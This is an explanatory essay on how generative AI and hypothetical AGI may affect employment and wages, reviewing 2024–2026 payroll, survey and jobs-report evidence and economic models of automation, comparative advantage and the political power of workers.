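Forecasts about generative AI are as far apart as the earlier ones. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites two from 2025. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

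The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. Their August 2026 revision covers data up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

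They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (89 rather than 110, from a base of 100), compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

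The gap in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed occupations opened because firms hired fewer newcomers. Most young workers did not lose jobs they already had, and departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least. There was hardly any gap in basic pay. The employment gap was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

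The 19 per cent is a gap in employment between more and less exposed occupations, not a count of jobs destroyed. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer takes a job in a less exposed occupation, the gap widens because the more exposed group has one fewer worker and the less exposed group has one more. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 per cent.

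Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. It survives when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, but three findings count against a simple reading:

- Allowing for how many people in each occupation have degrees halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from about 18 percentage points to 9. Education could be a separate cause, for instance if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared. Or it could be part of how AI does its damage, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.
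- The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. Some of the fall therefore only undid a boom, though about 17 points of it did not.
- In a large national survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, small enough to be chance. The payroll data gave 13.2 points for a comparable period.

The discrepancy with the national survey is the most troubling, because the ADP sample leans towards larger firms and exposed occupations. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives some independent support for the ADP findings. Among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. Those who made that move, like the knitter who turned to labouring,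 do not count as unemployed.

The Danish evidence is a more direct test of whether AI is responsible, because it includes who used it. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations including software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with similar ones that had not. On average, chatbots had made no difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent.

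At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, however, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks because of the chatbots, such as checking their output. This is a small example of the reinstatement effect. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but the decline was no more likely at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

That last result is the best evidence that something other than AI caused the early part of the decline, but it is not conclusive. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve, or because it has lost business to a rival that uses AI, and a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss both. The records also end in 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's SIEPR, notes that the decline in entry-level jobs in the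 American payroll data became notable only in 2024 once Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had added further controls. By then AI was a more plausible cause than it had been in 2022.

### Missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers said the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", which fits the payroll data.

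The shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the 33.4 million jobs on the trend line, and it depends on the assumption that the trend would otherwise have held. The researchers say higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic may explain part of it. The timing also points to other causes, because Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the start of the cuts to long before AI could threaten many office jobs. Some of the decline has reversed. Professional and business services, a large part of office work, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

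### Reading the November 2026 figures

US unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025. Payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a rise of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and another who called it "shockingly weak".

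The fall of 6,000 in payroll employment is statistically indistinguishable from no change, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as significant only if it reaches about 122,000. The two headline numbers come from different surveys, one of employers and one of households.

The unemployment rate can fall without anybody finding work. To count as unemployed, a person without a job must generally have looked for one in the past four weeks, and anyone who stops looking leaves the labour force. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) had put unemployment at 4.6 per cent. In a labour force of about 171 million, the drop since then means about a million fewer unemployed people. But Rainey reports that the labour force also shrank by about a million over the year, so on these figures the number of people in work hardly changed. Part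 of the shrinkage may be statistical, since the Bureau revises its population estimates every January.

There is little sign that AI drove these people out of the labour force. In October only 448,000 people were "discouraged", meaning they wanted work but had stopped looking because they believed there was none, and that number had changed little. Lower immigration is a likelier explanation. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that policymakers think the economy may now need far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. Unemployment has not risen faster in occupations more exposed to AI either. According to SIEPR, it rose after 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Pay was weaker than employment, with hourly wages up 3 per cent over the year and prices up 3.7 per cent.

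These figures are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026, but they are not evidence about what AGI would do. AGI means AI that can perform every task people can, and employers do not yet have it. While some tasks still need people, displaced workers can move to those tasks and employment can stay high. The number of American horses had grown for sixty years by 1900, but that growth was no guide to what would happen once tractors could replace them. A jump in unemployment next year would not prove Leontief right either, since an ordinary recession could cause it.

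Amodei's forecast is easier to test because it gives a range of dates. The earliest passed in 2026, with unemployment near 4 per cent, and the latest is in 2030.

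## What economic models say when machines can do every task

In May 2026 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, which describes the fear of permanent mass unemployment from AI as the lump of labour fallacy "with updated branding". The firm agrees that the price of thinking is collapsing, but expects cheap thinking to create new industries, as cheap energy did. It points out that the United States lost about a million bookkeepers to spreadsheets and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies employ half as many people as in 2000, but the agents who left found other work, and the pay of those who stayed rose from 87 to 99 per cent of the average. On this view, the pessimists must be assuming that human wants will suddenly stop growing.

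Models in which machines can do every task need not assume a fixed amount of work. People's wants could grow forever while machines did both the new work and the old. A spreadsheet could not do the financial analyst's job, and a booking website could not do whatever the travel agent did next, but AGI by definition could do both. A reader of Byrnes (2025), *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, imagined an economy with a hundred AIs for every person, in which every human is unemployed but the unemployment rate, counting AIs as workers, is only 1 per cent.

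Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, contrasts the lump-of-labour rebuttal with another regularity that economists accept. The rebuttal is that when a population grows, people find new things to do and labour keeps its value. The other regularity is that when demand for a manufactured good grows, factories make more of it and the price usually falls. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured good. If new uses for it appear faster than new chips and robots, its work will stay expensive and people can earn a good living alongside it. If the chips and robots appear faster, people will compete with something very cheap. Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run, based on how much computing a human brain seems to do.

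David Autor gave reasons in 2015 to doubt that machines would ever do everything. People can do many things without being able to state the rules they follow, so programmers cannot write those rules down. Machine learning avoids this problem by learning from examples, but Autor noted that some researchers expected it to be right on average and miss the exceptions that matter most. Language models have since weakened his argument for office work, because they learned to write and program without anyone spelling out the rules. His argument remains stronger for physical work in places not set up for robots. Economists who model AGI set this dispute aside and ask what would happen if it arrived.

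### A race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work down into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they would measure by the computing a machine needs to do each one. Either capital or people can do the tasks below a certain frontier, which moves up the ranking as technology improves, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

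The model has no reinstatement effect, because Korinek and Suh assume that new jobs only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for AI was a new job, for example, but it combines the old tasks of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result. If they are right, new jobs cannot help people once machines can do all the component tasks.

Suppose an economy has 10 units of capital, 1 unit of labour, productivity of 1 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that firms can only partly replace one task with another. If *s* is the share of tasks that machines can do, output is 1 ÷ [*s*²/10 + (1 − *s*)²] and the wage is output squared times (1 − *s*)². These formulas hold until *s* reaches 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

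| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% (10/11) | 11 | 1 | 9% |

With no automation, the capital is useless. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their work is valuable because labour is scarcer than capital. When half the tasks are automated, each automated task has ten times as much capital as each remaining task has labour. The wage peaks when about 70 per cent are automated. After that, people crowd into so few tasks that their work stops being scarce, and once 10/11 of tasks are automated, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. Further automation changes nothing because no spare capital is left.

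The wage is then back to what people earned with no machines, although output is eleven times as high. It has collapsed while 9 per cent of tasks still need people, so pay could fall before AGI arrives. Everyone in the model has a job throughout, so an economist could correctly deny that machines had caused lasting unemployment, even though wages had fallen by nearly four-fifths from their peak.

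More capital can prevent the fall in wages as long as some tasks still need people. With 100 units of capital instead of 10, the wage at 90 per cent automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2. At full automation, the wage would be 1 however much capital there was.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise forever if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so that some always remain for people, and if the share of remaining tasks shrinks more slowly than capital can grow. With the values used in their simulations, that share must shrink by less than 18 per cent a year. This limit is generous because it equals the growth rate of their fully automated economy, which is far faster than the world economy has ever grown. A less productive economy would have to automate more slowly to keep wages rising.

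In Korinek and Suh's model, if AGI arrives, no tasks remain that only people can do, and no rate of saving can keep wages from collapsing. When they simulate full automation over 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The starting values in these simulations imply that the wage ends up nearly two-thirds lower than it began. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks, and in that case wages begin to recover after about nine years.

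### The price of replacing a worker

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), by Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task framework with Acemoglu, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about pay. It assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any task and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as energy production. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would limit growth in the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work that is not worth the compute.

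Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, a worker adds no more to output than the compute needed to replace her would add. Employers won't pay her more than that, since they could use the compute instead. If machines also do her kind of work, competition between employers keeps her pay from falling below that level, because hiring her frees compute for other uses. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than that level, since otherwise employers would have automated their work too.

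Pay therefore stops growing while output continues to grow with compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Even at the higher brain estimate, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. Labour's share of income would be practically zero, even if nobody's pay had fallen.

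To show that average wages would rise, Restrepo imagines a representative group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AGI, where they produce and earn what they did before. In an efficient economy, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must add at least as much to output by staying. Since competitive employers pay workers what they add, the average wage with AGI cannot be below the old one.

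But the old economy in this proof has no compute. Korinek and Suh's model gives almost the same result for that comparison, because its wage at full automation equals the wage with no machines. The large fall they report is from today's wage, which is high because people already work with machines that cannot do the whole job. A group that wanted to live as people do now would have to take today's machines into the zone and pay the AGI economy's price for them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, therefore say it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move to full automation that started from today's partial automation.

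Some workers also lose out in Restrepo's own account of the transition. Total wages rise smoothly if a shortage of compute holds automation back, but if the algorithms hold it back, a worker's pay drops suddenly when machines can do the last of her tasks, because she loses the premium she earned for being hard to replace.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as he assumes. Yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, though gains in graphics chips lasted longer and better algorithms can compensate for slower hardware progress. They add that AI may be able to do a job but still cost more than a person. They cite an estimate for computer vision in which people remain worth employing for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. These are good reasons to expect a slower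 transition, but they do not show that wages would hold up afterwards.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the blogger and former finance professor Noah Smith (2024) made a popular version of the argument from scarce compute, based on comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, an AI that is busy with one task cannot do another, so it may make economic sense to leave some tasks to people. Many readers took this as a promise of plentiful, high-paying jobs, but when Smith reposted the piece two years later, he said he had claimed only that such jobs were possible.

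Suppose a person cooks 5 meals an hour and an AI cooks 50. If cooking is the task where the person does best relative to the AI, an hour of human work is worth at most a tenth of an hour of AI time. If AI time is scarce enough to earn $200 an hour in drug research, each meal the AI cooks costs $4 in lost research, so a restaurant can pay a human cook up to $20 an hour. If AI time is so plentiful that it earns only $1 an hour, the cook gets at most 10 cents an hour. Comparative advantage holds in both cases. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues, the principle does not guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

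Whether 10 cents an hour means poverty depends on what else has become cheap. The cook's hourly wage will always buy the cooking for five meals, because that is what he supplies in an hour. This is a simple example of Restrepo's argument. But a meal also needs ingredients, and growing them takes land and energy that the owners of AI may want for data centres. If the ingredients for one meal cost $1, the cook has to work ten hours to buy them. Smith accepts that his argument fails if people and AI compete for the same scarce resources.

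Buildings and machinery could be scarce for a time too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* treats AGI as an enormous increase in the labour supply, which could grow much faster than physical capital because software is easy to copy. In a standard model where labour receives two-thirds of income, multiplying the workforce by a thousand without adding equipment would cut wages to a tenth of their previous level. The Mariel boatlift, by comparison, enlarged Miami's labour force by 7 per cent.

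More factories can eventually be built, but land and minerals are in fixed supply. In a simulation by Korinek and Suh where such resources receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always need people. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents added together would still rise, though tenants would not receive the rents. Automated research could offset the effect of fixed resources, since in Korinek and Suh's model it raises everyone's productivity and eventually lifts wages again. They do not model the two effects together, so they cannot tell which would be stronger.

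### Work that people want from people

Some jobs might survive because customers or voters want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. In their 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start to hold automation back in year 14. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced. The preference for people may not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would become difficult to defend keeping human judges.

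Demand could also protect human work without government help. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) illustrates this with a consumer whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human work, such as live music. The maximum satisfaction from machine-made goods is ten times the maximum from human work. Yet if *L* stays at 1, human work takes 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when *K* is 5 and 99 per cent when *K* is 10. Its share rises because the price of machine-made goods collapses as people get their fill of them, while human work stays scarce.

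The essay's author nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because inventors would keep finding new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would one day earn nearly all income, since horses, cheese and yurts would become plentiful. Instead, people invented cars and telephones. Original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales likewise fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now, although no other company may sell it. Time also limits demand for human performers, because people at a concert give up an evening of machine-made entertainment that may be far better.

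These are analogies, and Forethought grants that human performers could be an exception, because people still prefer to watch other people play chess. The forecast also concerns labour's share of income, which can fall while wages rise. Even if labour's share were high, most of it might go to a few stars. For now, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of the US economy.

Work done by people also needs customers with money, as Ricardo saw. Byrnes points out that if people can earn only by serving one another, they will gradually pass their wealth to the owners of AI as they buy what AI makes. So some of them need another source of income, such as capital or government payments.

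### Losing the power to stop work

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, whereas with AGI "we would not be missed". Workers could then no longer exert pressure by striking, whatever they were paid.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this worry to politics in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and firms serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and employees. If AI filled those roles, the pressure to serve people would weaken, even if no AI tried to seize power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare AGI to oil. Rulers who live on oil revenue have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them, and AGI could put every government in that position. Restrepo's wage model assumes that workers are paid the value of what they add, but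 Thompson and colleagues warn that this might no longer hold if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

One reply is that people can have power without working. Pensioners do, because they vote. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Using data going back to 1800, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross answered in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, once governments had taken the revenue from foreign companies. Strong institutions may well protect people who are no longer needed as workers. But even the richest oil states have needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and a government with AGI might not need them.
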